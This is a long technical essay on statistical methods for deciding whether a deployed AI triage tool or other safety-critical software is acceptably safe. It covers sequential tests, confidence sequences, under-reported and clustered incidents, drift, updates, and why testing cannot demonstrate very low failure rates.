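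In the triage example, the score reaches 20 after 40 days without an incident, and each incident adds 18.5 days to the wait. This schedule is nearly the same as Wald's acceptance line. But the guarantee no longer depends on a rejection line or a planned end, so the hospital can withdraw the tool at any time for any reason without raising the consumer's risk.

*Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2024) proves these results for events whose rate varies over time. They therefore hold for the hospital even if the tool is more dangerous at night than by day, as long as incidents remain independent and the claim is about the average rate so far. The paper gives Ville's bound as an exact 5%, which is correct for the triage score because it climbs smoothly between incidents. A score that rises at each incident can jump past 20,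 and the true chance of reaching 20 is then below 5%.

The score still relies on a single good rate. According to *YEAST* (2024), Wald's test is limited in general use because it needs one specific alternative. For example, a triage tool with one incident in 15,000 cases may never pass because its score tends to fall, even though that rate is better than the unacceptable one.

Lindon and Kallus avoid this by averaging the score over many possible rates, weighted by a gamma distribution. If Λ is the number of incidents expected at the rate being tested, and the gamma distribution has a shape parameter of 1, the averaged score is

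M = N! · exp(Λ) / (1 + Λ)^(N+1)

With enough exposure, this score reaches 20 for any long-run average rate that differs from the tested one. The price is a longer wait when the tool really is good:

| Incidents | Fixed plan chosen in advance | Wald's test | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 days | 39 days | 47 days |
| 1 | 47 days | 58 days | 72 days |
| 2 | 63 days | 76 days | 93 days |
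| 3 | 78 days | 95 days | 112 days |
| 5 | 105 days | 132 days | 147 days |

A developer can't fairly ask to use the first column and also be free to extend the monitoring. If the hospital knows it will review the record only on certain dates, it can improve on the figures in the last column. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* notes that a boundary designed for a fixed schedule of looks can be more powerful than one that covers every moment.

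The averaged score also produces a *confidence sequence*, a range of rates that the hospital updates as the data arrive. The range contains every rate whose score is still below 20. With probability at least 95%, it contains the true average rate at all times, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that probability only at one chosen time. After 30 days without an incident, the upper end is one in 6,300 cases, and after 47 days it falls to one in 10,000. The hospital could publish the range every morning without weakening the guarantee.

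### Accepting a low rate and detecting a high one

All of these acceptance rules treat the tool as unacceptable until there is enough evidence that it is acceptable. Most continuous monitoring in medicine and software starts from the opposite assumption, that a product causes no extra harm, and raises an alarm when the data contradict it.

Vaccine surveillance is the best-developed example. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on electronic health records, borrowed sequential tests from industry in order to check its data every week. Surveillance teams now often use the *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* sets out the procedure:

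1. Before surveillance starts, the analysts calculate a critical value from the type of model, the tolerated chance of a false alarm, the number of planned looks and the expected amount of data at each look.
2. At each look, they find the rate that fits the data best. If it is no higher than the baseline, they set the test statistic to zero.
3. Otherwise they calculate how much more probable the data are at the best-fitting rate than at the baseline, and take the logarithm.
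4. If this exceeds the critical value, they declare a signal.

For Poisson counts with N observed events and μ expected ones, the statistic is N · ln(N/μ) − (N − μ) whenever N exceeds μ. Analysts don't need to specify an alternative rate, because it is estimated from the data. But fitting the rate to the data makes chance fluctuations look more significant. A single triage incident among the first 100 cases would be about 150 times as probable at the best-fitting rate as at the good rate. A limit of 20 on this ratio would therefore cause too many false alarms, so the critical value has to account for the fitting.

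*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 18 vaccine studies, found that 61% used tests of this family and that most tested weekly. Two-thirds only looked for signals and didn't follow them up with a more robust study. A signal is a reason to investigate, and the baseline is often a weakness of these tests. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* (2024) compared the rates of 15 health outcomes in US children each month with rates from earlier years. It describes this as rapid screening with limited control for other differences between the groups.

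The Datalink had the same problem in an early trial of its methods. An older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, contrary to earlier studies. The recorded seizure rates had changed a lot over time, most likely because the sites had become better at collecting data. A hospital could make the same mistake if it compared incidents recorded with its AI tool in use to those its nurses recorded before the tool arrived.

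The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a product is safe. Suppose the hospital uses a likelihood-ratio alarm that has at most a 5% chance of ever going off for a good tool. About 62% of tools failing at the unacceptable rate would not set it off within 30 days, so a month without an alarm does not prove that a developer's tool has a low failure rate.

An alarm shows that the incident rate is above the baseline, here one in 40,000, but it doesn't prove that the tool is unacceptable. A tool with one incident in 20,000 cases will eventually set off a sufficiently sensitive alarm, even if the hospital would accept that rate. The hospital may need both tests, one to decide whether to accept the tool and another to warn of excess harm before and after that decision.

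Software companies face a related problem when they release an update to a few users first and compare those users' crashes with everyone else's. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) points out that analysts can keep making the comparison more precise indefinitely. Developers want to stop once the two versions are similar enough, so the paper adds a rule for accepting a small difference and an upper bound on the data required. This makes the detection test more like an acceptance test, but someone must first decide how much extra harm counts as small.

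### After a failure and a repair

The discussion so far has assumed that the tool does not change during monitoring. In practice, the developer will usually find the cause of an incident, fix it and argue that incidents from before the fix should no longer count.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examines this argument for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Outside the licensing process, the utility volunteered to show the regulator with 99% confidence that the software failed on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. This takes about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure. The regulator would require the same test again after any failure and repair. This seemed conservative because it gave no credit for the successful demands before the failure.

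Littlewood and Wright show that restarting the monitoring period after a repair can be too lenient, because it discards the failure along with the rest of the earlier record. Their alternative keeps the whole record and gives no credit for the repair. Nobody knows how much of the failure rate was due to the fault that the engineers removed. The failure rates caused by individual software faults differ by several orders of magnitude, so even a perfect repair may hardly change the overall rate.

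With a uniform prior and the same 99% requirement, the software needs 4,602 demands in total if none fails and 6,635 if one does. If demand 1,000 fails, another 5,635 must succeed, which is more than the original test required. If the failure instead comes on demand 4,602, the last of the original test, only 2,033 more are needed. When the failure comes after demand 2,033, this rule requires fewer further demands than restarting the test.

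Littlewood and Wright therefore prefer a claim about future performance, a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed. They chose these figures because the test also takes 4,602 demands if none fails. With one failure, the total rises to 9,229. Even if that failure comes on the last demand of the first test, 4,627 more demands remain. The remaining test is always longer than the original one, so a developer never gains from a failure.

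For events in continuous use, they give a formula that also works for the triage tool. To claim with probability 1 − α that the next t0 cases will pass without an incident, after j incidents in t cases, the hospital needs

(t / (t + t0))^(j+1) = 1 − α

Here α is the tolerated chance of an incident in those cases, not the producer's risk. If we set α to 5% and choose t0 to keep the first period at 30 days, the total is 61 days with one incident and 91 with two. After an incident on day 12, the repaired tool would need 49 more days, compared with 30 after a restart.

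The rule also does well by the classical measure. If the repair makes no difference, a tool at the unacceptable rate has about a 5.9% chance of ever passing, even if the hospital never ends the trial. With unlimited restarts, the same tool would be certain to pass eventually.

The rule assumes that the repair leaves the failure rate no worse. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that this is a serious gap, because a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any size. An update that changes the tool substantially needs a separate judgement about whether the old record still applies.

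### When no later record is long enough

The uniform prior is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it specifies the probability of every possible failure rate. Salako and Muhammad recalculated Littlewood and Wright's example with the worst-case priors of conservative Bayesian inference. They divided the possible failure probabilities into three ranges and gave each range its weight under the uniform prior. The lowest range ends at one in a million, and the middle range ends at one in 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000, depending on the version.

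The total demands required for the claim about the next 46 are:

| Failures | Uniform prior | Middle range ends at 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 50,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 39,294 | 40,440 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 | 59,357 | 62,567 |

The conservative totals are about nine or ten times as large with no failures and about six or seven times as large with one. Recalculation confirms all of them except 52,320, which is too low. That figure places the middle range's probability at one failure in a million demands. Placing it at one in 10,000, which the constraints also allow, is less favourable to the software and raises the total to about 61,100. (The paper's text also gives 39,394 in one place where the table has the correct 39,294.)

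The totals are large because the starting belief is very weak. A uniform prior gives only a 0.01% probability to failure rates below one in 10,000. The conservative method can put nearly all of the remaining probability at about one failure in 4,200 demands. Software that fails at that rate is slightly too unreliable for the claim but still produces long runs without a failure, so ruling out that rate takes tens of thousands of demands. An assessor with good evidence from development would start from a stronger belief and need fewer demands.

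Salako and Muhammad prove that, after a failure, no number of later successes is enough to restore confidence if the middle range extends to rates that are too high. For the claim about the next 46 demands, the limit is about one failure in 4,600. If the middle range extends to one in 1,000, all of its probability could lie at that upper end, where the chance of 46 successes in a row is only 95.5%. Further testing can rule out worse rates but can't show that the true rate is better than one in 1,000.

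If an assessor assigns probabilities to only two ranges of failure rate, a single failure reduces the guaranteed probability to zero. This applies to the triage assessor who was 80% sure of a rate of one in 40,000 or lower, and who needed 21 days of monitoring if no incidents occurred. That belief allows the whole 80% to be on a failure rate of exactly zero, which the first incident rules out. The remaining 20% could all be on unacceptable rates.

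If the assessor can also justify saying that no triage tool has a rate below one in a million, the worst case no longer includes a perfect tool, and 62 days in total are enough with one incident. The assessor should say this before monitoring starts, because saying it afterwards would look like an attempt to rescue the tool.

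## Missed incidents, clustered incidents and system updates

The monitoring periods calculated so far depend on the assumptions that staff record every incident and every case, that incidents occur independently, and that the tool and its patients stay the same. When one of these assumptions fails, the hospital usually needs a longer period, and sometimes no period is long enough.

### Missed and late incidents

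Suppose staff record each incident with probability p. The number of recorded incidents then has a mean of pλT instead of λT, so the zero-incident period becomes

T = ln(1/β) / (p · λ1)

If staff detect only half of the incidents, the 30-day plan needs 60 days. A hospital that believes its records are complete and stops after 30 days will accept an unacceptable tool 22% of the time instead of 5%. Under the 105-day plan, which allows five incidents, the consumer's risk rises from 5% to 57%. A tool that harms one patient in 10,000 now has the same record as one that harms one in 20,000, and the longer plan accepts tools with that record more than half the time.

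To correct the period, the hospital has to estimate p. Auditing randomly chosen records helps little, because even an unacceptable tool has only about three incidents in 30 days, and reviewers who check a tenth of the records will usually find none. They can do better by checking records that suggest harm, such as those of patients whom the tool ranked as non-urgent and who were in intensive care two days later. They can also take triage incidents already known from complaints and check how many of them staff had reported. If staff had reported 10 out of 20, the estimate of p is 50%, but with so few incidents the lower 95% limit is only 30%. A hospital that uses the lower limit has to monitor for 99 days. Its total consumer's risk is then at most 10%, with 5% from the chance that p is below 30% and 5% from the plan itself.

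*Capture-recapture* is another way to estimate p, by comparing two reporting channels. Suppose that over the past year nurses reported 12 triage incidents and a review of unexpected intensive-care admissions found 10, with six on both lists. The nurses caught six of the reviewers' 10 (60%), and the reviewers caught six of the nurses' 12 (50%). If the channels are independent, together they miss 40% × 50% = 20% of incidents. A hospital that counts incidents from either channel therefore detects 80% of them and needs to monitor for 37 days.

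It is hard to guarantee that the two channels are independent. A patient who goes home after a wrong ranking and dies elsewhere is on neither list. If there were 20 such patients, neither list would change, but the true detection rate would be 40% and the hospital would need 75 days. Channels that depend on the same staff or medical records are likely to miss the same incidents, which makes the estimate of p too high.

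Detection can also differ greatly between types of incident. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied crashes that operators of self-driving vehicles had reported to the US road safety regulator. Each report contains a written account and separate structured fields. Jang had a language model read the accounts and judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The model wrongly excluded 7.5% of the crashes with a recorded injury, because the account never mentioned the injury, and 46% of the crashes where another field named a police agency. The operators wrote the accounts themselves, which also affected which vehicle seemed to have hit the other. The contact points showed that the self-driving vehicle had struck the other one in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only seven of these from the text.

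A reporting delay adds the same amount of time to any monitoring period. Suppose staff take 14 days to discover and report a harmful delay in treatment. On day 30 they know only about incidents from the first 16 days, and an unacceptable tool has a 20% chance of a clean record. The hospital should count 30 days of cases and wait another 14 days before it decides. If staff also detect only half of the incidents, the hospital needs 60 days of cases and decides on day 74. In a sequential test, the hospital should leave out cases less than 14 days old, because otherwise it would count them as free of incidents before staff could have reported any.

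### Unknown exposure

A hospital may know how many incidents occurred but not how many cases the tool handled. If nurses consulted it for between 60% and 100% of arrivals, it may have handled only 18,000 cases in 30 days without an incident. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of one incident in 6,000 cases, so the hospital can't yet accept the tool.

Most operators of self-driving vehicles don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Jang therefore compares the mix of crash types. The federal files contain 2,450 relevant crashes from 2021 to 2026, including 828 from years with comparable data on human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless vehicles' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. But these shares don't show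 how often the vehicles crash, because they would be the same if a fleet had ten times as many crashes of every type.

Jang also uses *quasi-induced exposure*, which uses the number of times a vehicle is struck to estimate how much it was on the road. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. The method assumes that vehicles are struck in proportion to their exposure, which would be false if driverless vehicles braked more abruptly. Jang finds that they were not stationary unusually often when hit from behind, but this is only weak evidence against abrupt braking, since a vehicle that brakes hard may still be moving when it is hit. However, even if abrupt braking doubled the number of times they were struck, the corrected ratio would be about one to four.

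Anyone who counts reports instead of crashes may count the same crash more than once. About 800 of the 3,773 filings in Jang's data were older versions or duplicates of other filings. The same could happen in a hospital if a nurse, a doctor and the patient's family all reported one delayed treatment.

### Near misses as a substitute for harm

Harmful incidents are rare, so a developer might propose counting near misses, such as wrong rankings that a nurse corrects in time. If there are 20 near misses for every harmful incident, the unacceptable rate becomes one near miss in 500 cases. This shortens the 105-day plan to just over five days, with the same two risks.

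The shorter plan depends on there being 20 near misses per harmful incident. If this tool has only ten, an unacceptable tool passes 57% of the time, just as it does when staff miss half of the incidents. To check the ratio, the hospital would have to wait for harmful incidents, which the shorter plan was meant to avoid. A good tool takes about 400 days to produce ten of them, and the estimated ratio would still have a standard error of about a third of its value. The hospital would normally have to take the ratio from other hospitals or an earlier version of the tool.

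Even a ratio that was once correct can change. If nurses stop checking the tool, near misses, like overrides, become rarer even as harm rises. An update that fixes only harmless errors also reduces near misses without making patients safer.

Jang found this problem with towing, which accident researchers often treat as a sign of a serious crash. Fleet operators tow a self-driving vehicle whenever it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Only the self-driving vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. When Jang counted any tow as serious, serious crashes while reversing seemed ten times as common among driverless vehicles as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other party's vehicle, there were none.

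A high number of near misses is still a good reason to investigate or stop early, but a low number is a much weaker reason to accept early unless the hospital has recent evidence that near misses and harm rise and fall together.

### Clustered incidents

Triage incidents can share a cause. A software fault might misrank every patient with chest pain on a single night, or an unfamiliar infection might confuse the tool for a week. If incidents come in groups of three, the unacceptable rate means one group per 30,000 cases, so the 30-day zero-incident plan has to run for 90 days. A hospital that stops after 30 days accepts an unacceptable tool 37% of the time.

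Clustering can also make good tools fail more often. Under the 105-day plan, which allows up to five incidents, a tool passes with one group of three incidents but fails with two. An unacceptable tool then passes 14% of the time instead of 5%, and a good tool fails 22% of the time instead of 5%. As with Waymo's monthly disengagements, the count varies more than the Poisson model allows, and here its variance is three times its mean. A short record of harmful incidents contains too few events to measure clustering, so the hospital has to judge it from the likely causes. The hospital can also count each group as a single event if it sets the unacceptable rate in groups as well.

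Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor be unsure whether failures cluster. They use a model by the statistician Klotz with two unknown quantities. One is x, the average probability that a case fails, and the other is q, the probability that the next case also fails after a failure. If q equals x, cases are independent. If q is larger, failures tend to come in runs. The probability of n cases without a failure is

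(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − q)x / (1 − x)]^(n − 1)

With q = 2/3, failures come in runs of three on average, and this formula also gives 90 days. With q = 1, the probability of a clean record is 1 − x for any n, so an unacceptable tool has a 99.99% chance of a clean record however long the hospital monitors it.

An assessor can't easily rule out q = 1, even though it sounds absurd. All the cases so far may have been unusually easy, or staff may have no way of noticing the failures.

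### When more clean days lower confidence

Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to assessors with weaker prior beliefs. Their result applies to the triage assessor from earlier, who was 80% sure that the incident rate was one in 40,000 or lower and needed 21 clean days. Suppose this assessor also sees a 1% chance that failures cluster. In the worst case, the whole 1% belongs to a tool just above the unacceptable rate with q = 1. The guaranteed probability that the tool is acceptable is then

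0.8 · exp(−T/40,000) / [0.8 · exp(−T/40,000) + 0.19 · exp(−T/10,000) + 0.01]

This table compares an assessor who has no doubt about independence with assessors who have a 1% or 2% doubt:

| Days without an incident | No doubt | 1% doubt | 2% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 89% | 88% |
| 21 | 95% | 93% | 92% |
| 40 | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 87% | 77% |
| 365 | over 99.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

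With a 1% doubt, the hospital reaches 95% on day 30 and falls below it again after day 54. With a 2% doubt it never reaches 95%.

Confidence falls because even a good tool should eventually have an incident. At a rate of one in 40,000, it averages about nine a year, so its chance of a year with none is about one in 9,000. After a year with no reported incidents, a fault in the reporting is more plausible, and the hospital should check for one before treating the year as good news. But the percentages are lower limits, and an assessor with reason to expect much lower incident rates could remain more confident.

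The guaranteed probability doesn't fall if the assessor believes the system might be perfect. If the assessor were 80% confident that the triage tool never fails, the guaranteed probability with a 1% doubt would climb towards 98.8% and stay there. Salako and Zhao consider such a belief plausible for a simple nuclear shutdown system but not for software that relies on machine learning. Without it, the assessor needs other evidence against the pessimistic explanations. For the triage tool, this could be an audit of the reporting and a check that the patients were typical.

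A few failures can also help. If q were 1, a tool would fail either always or never, so a record with both failures and successes rules that value out. Further clean cases can then raise the guaranteed probability towards certainty, but each failure greatly increases the number of clean cases required, and consecutive failures increase it further. This works only if the assessor's initial belief in the tool is strong enough. If the failures are isolated and the assessor thinks clustering is at least as probable as the tool having met its goal, the guaranteed probability stays at zero.

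Salako and Zhao's limits are very sensitive to small doubts about whether tests are independent. In one example, software completes 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who is certain of independence can claim with 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in about 21,000 tests. With a 0.35% doubt, the limit rises to about one failure in ten tests. (Salako and Zhao describe the difference as four orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 2,000.) That limit is too weak to help anyone decide whether to accept the software. The result is more useful as a warning that the conventional calculation assumes complete certainty about independence, which few assessors have.

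### One bad hospital in a pooled record

Developers can shorten monitoring by pooling data from several hospitals, but pooling can hide a high incident rate at one of them. Ten hospitals with 1,000 cases a day each would complete the 105-day plan in under 11 days. Suppose nine of them have the good rate, but the tenth has one incident per 5,000 cases, twice the unacceptable rate. The pooled rate is about one in 23,500, and the tool passes 71% of the time. When it passes, all ten hospitals accept it, including the tenth, which would almost certainly have rejected it after monitoring its own cases for 105 days.

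Separate tests avoid this but cause more false rejections. If the tool is good everywhere and all ten hospitals run the 105-day plan, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will reject it. A regulator may use the pooled rate to judge total harm, but a hospital judging whether the tool is safe for its own patients needs its own record, or evidence that its patients and staff resemble those elsewhere.

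The same problem occurs within a hospital. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, warn that average measures can hide declining performance in particular groups of patients. The triage hospital would need almost 600 days to collect 29,957 cases from a group that makes up 5% of arrivals. No practical monitoring period is long enough to check every small group separately, so the hospital also needs targeted tests before release.

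### Changes during and after monitoring

A tool's incident rate can change when the developer updates the model. It can also change when the software stays the same but the patients or staff change, which is known as *drift*. If the developer repairs a fault, counting incidents from before the repair makes the current version look worse than it is.

Suppose the triage tool has the good rate for 20 days and the unacceptable rate for the next ten. It would average 1.5 incidents over the 30 days, with a 22% chance of none. If there were none, the hospital would accept a tool whose failure rate is unacceptable on the day of the decision. Changes after acceptance are even harder to guard against. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a certificate that ends observation cannot bound the harm from a system whose behaviour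 changes after acceptance.

Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found monitoring plans for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. They propose regular statistical tests for three kinds of drift in predictive systems, excluding generative models. *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs, such as an increase in older patients. *Label shift* is a change in how common each outcome is, such as during a flu season. *Concept drift* is a change in the link between inputs and outcomes, such as when a new disease appears and the same symptoms call for a different ranking.

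Their procedure has two stages:

1. The hospital compares data from before and after deployment and tests whether the distribution has changed.
2. If it has, the hospital tests whether performance has dropped by more than a margin chosen beforehand. If so, it looks for the patients most affected.

The procedure can give an early warning of some changes, since a hospital can compare patients' ages and symptoms without waiting for anyone to be harmed. But with 1,000 patients a day, it will soon detect differences too small to matter. When the data have many variables, the tests may instead miss real changes. The second stage also requires the correct answers, which in medicine are often late, expensive or never available.

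Dolin and colleagues' tests also treat performance as unchanged until the data show otherwise, like the safety alarms discussed earlier. Suppose a change doubles the share of wrong rankings from 5% to 10%, and reviewers check 100 rankings from before the change and 100 from after. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss the increase about 60% of the time. Before approving a changed tool, the hospital should require evidence that performance has not dropped by more than the margin, which takes more data.

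When repairs make a tool safer over time, developers often want the trend to count as evidence of safety, as in the changing-rate plans for self-driving cars. Zhao and colleagues consider predictions from past disengagements valuable for planning but not a basis for assessing safety. A developer can use the trend to decide when a trial is worth starting, while the hospital judges the version it will use.

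### What to do after an update

The simplest response to an update is to restart the monitoring period. This avoids having to judge how similar the versions are, but a tool updated monthly would rarely complete 30 days. Restarting can also be too lenient if the old version had incidents, as Littlewood and Wright found for repaired software.

Alternatively, the hospital can carry over part of the old record. If it gives 30 clean days half weight in a power prior, they count as 15, and it needs 15 more. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine old and new evidence for a self-driving car. In its example, the car stays in the same city while rain, darkness and traffic change with the season. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related method that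 also uses the assessor's prior confidence that the software has no faults. With this method, data from before the change can strengthen a claim when there are few data from after it.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) objects that data from earlier versions probably can't support a claim about a new machine-learning component, because nobody can explain the models well enough. A conventional bug fix changes the output for a limited set of inputs, but retraining can change it for any input. This is a serious objection to choosing the weight of the old data by intuition, but less serious if the hospital runs both versions on the same patients. If the two versions agree on 98% of the rankings, the old record is still relevant to those, and staff can check the other 20 patients a day by hand.

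A third approach is to argue that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, express this as a probability that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. In the triage example, suppose every version has either the good or the unacceptable rate. The old version has just reached a 95% probability of being good, after starting at 50% and completing 39 clean days. If the assessor is 90% sure that the update made it no worse, the new version is good with a probability of at least 85% (95% less 10%). The table gives the further clean days needed to return to 95%:

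| Confidence that the update is no worse | Guaranteed probability that the new version is good | Further clean days |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 3 |
| 90% | 85% | 16 |
| 80% | 75% | 25 |
| 50% | 45% | 42 |

At 50% confidence, the argument offers no advantage over starting again from an even chance, which would take 39 days. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious value for a bug fix, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. They see reason for higher confidence when the developer adds a safety check to an otherwise unchanged system, although a design error could still make the system worse.

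When failure rates can take any value, confidence that a new system is no worse than the old one gives less protection than it seems to. Littlewood and colleagues consider an assessor who is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is 0.00104. No number of further successes can bring this worst-case figure below 0.001, because the old system may have been exactly at its limit and the new one may be no better. To claim a lower failure probability, the assessor needs evidence that the old system may have been much better than its limit.

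Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old system's failure distribution as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose the old triage tool was equally likely to have a rate of one harmed patient in 40,000 or one in 1,000. If the hospital uses these odds for the new version, ten clean days practically rule out the worse rate, and the hospital is 99.99% sure that the tool is acceptable. But if the old rate was one in 1,000, the update may have lowered it only to just above the acceptable limit of one in 10,000. A tool with that rate often gets through ten days without an incident, so the probability that the new version is acceptable is only guaranteed to be at least 68%.

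In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system fails about once in 1,000 demands on average, and the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse. After 100,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case expected failure probability is about one in 38,000. Using the old system's distribution as the prior gives about one in 112,000, which is three times too optimistic. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the new system is no worse, the same 100,000 demands support an expected failure probability of about one in 8,800. A classical test needs only 40,394 demands to claim that figure with 99% confidence. The two claims differ slightly, because one is an expected value and the other an upper limit, but moderate confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one may not save any testing.

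The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to an environment that engineers believe is no more demanding. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused the inertial platform of Ariane 4 and wrongly believed that the new rocket would be no harder on it. A hospital that accepts a triage tool because of another hospital's clean record similarly assumes that its own patients are no harder to triage.

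## Rare severe incidents and staged deployment

A hospital that accepts one harmful incident per 40,000 triage cases would not accept one death per 40,000. Suppose the regulator also wants deaths caused by the tool to be rarer than one in a million cases. The zero-incident formula still works, with deaths as the incidents, but the required exposure grows in inverse proportion to the unacceptable rate:

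| Unacceptable rate | Cases needed without an incident | One hospital | 100 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 8 years | 30 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 82 years | 300 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years | 82 years |

Pooling the records of 100 hospitals makes it practical to verify a failure rate limit of one in a million, although pooled records can hide a high failure rate at one hospital. Even 100 hospitals are far too few to verify a limit of one in a billion.

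### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, because their rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this limit reasonable. It leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But they argue that nobody can show that complex software meets the limit until the software has been in use for a very long time.

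Their argument assumes that complex software may contain unknown design faults. Engineers can load a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry and infer that it will survive ordinary traffic. Software has no equivalent test, because it fails when particular events coincide rather than when some measurable stress gets too high.

A test without failures supports predictions only about as far ahead as the test has run. After t0 hours without a failure, an assessor who started with no opinion about the failure rate assigns a probability of t0/(t0 + t) to another t hours without one, as in Littlewood and Wright's formula for a record with no failures. Software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, engineers would first have to test for a billion hours,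 or about 114,000 years on one computer.

An assessor with a strong prior needs less testing, but then the prior provides nearly all of the confidence. Suppose the goal is an even chance of a million hours without a failure, and the engineers have time for only 1,000 hours of testing. With a gamma prior whose first parameter a is 1 and second parameter is b, the probability of running another t hours without a failure, after t0 failure-free hours of testing, is (b + t0)/(b + t0 + t). For this to equal one half, b has to be 999,000, which means the assessor must have believed before the test began that the system had an even chance of running 999,000 hours without a failure.

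The last premise is that no other evidence justifies such a prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider several kinds of evidence that might. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, an assessor with no earlier opinion should give the next one only an 11/12 (92%) chance of success. Debugging has diminishing returns because frequent faults show up first. In one command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Engineers can run several independently written programs and compare their outputs, but the programs tend to fail together on difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining all this evidence helps, but not by several orders of magnitude.

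Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in 1993 in a paper on life-critical real-time software. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, summarise the shared argument that engineers could neither show convincingly that the software had no faults nor feasibly test it enough to show that the remaining faults would rarely cause a catastrophe.

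Civil aviation regulators responded by certifying software on evidence that the developer followed good practice, without requiring a demonstrated numerical failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini object that this evidence provides far less assurance than the limit implies. They are right that it doesn't show the software meets the limit, although software without a proven failure rate can still be very reliable.

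A better response is to design the deployment so that safety doesn't depend on such a low rate. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide any reliability beyond that. In the hospital, a nurse could reassess every waiting patient after an hour, which would protect patients as long as the nurse didn't simply trust the tool's ranking.

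The argument is about what engineers can know in advance. Some products do have very low failure rates, and long use by many customers can show which ones. Driverless cars are now building up such a record of use.

### The RAND mileage figures

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. This figure comes from applying the zero-incident formula to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

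Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes much longer if it is only modestly safer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car with a true death rate 20% lower would have to drive 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is safer. An 80% chance takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If the car is only 5% safer, an 80% chance takes 215 billion miles.

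The 275 million mile figure is much lower because it assumes no deaths. A car that is 20% safer than human drivers would average 2.4 deaths over that distance and has only a 9% chance of none, so the producer's risk is 91%, compared with a consumer's risk of 5%. The car's death rate would have to be about 93% below the human one for an 80% chance of passing.

The larger figures allow for deaths, so the test has to tell two similar counts apart. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would average 124 deaths and the safer car 99. Counts of that size typically vary by about ten from chance alone, so the gap of 25 is just wide enough. If the car is 5% safer instead of 20%, the gap in rates shrinks to a quarter, and the required distance grows 19-fold. (Kalra and Paddock's formula ignores the fact that counts at the human rate vary slightly more than counts at the lower one. Correcting this raises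 the 11 billion miles to about 13 billion.)

The human rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because vehicles improved, so a driverless car that matches an old average may be worse than the cars it replaces.

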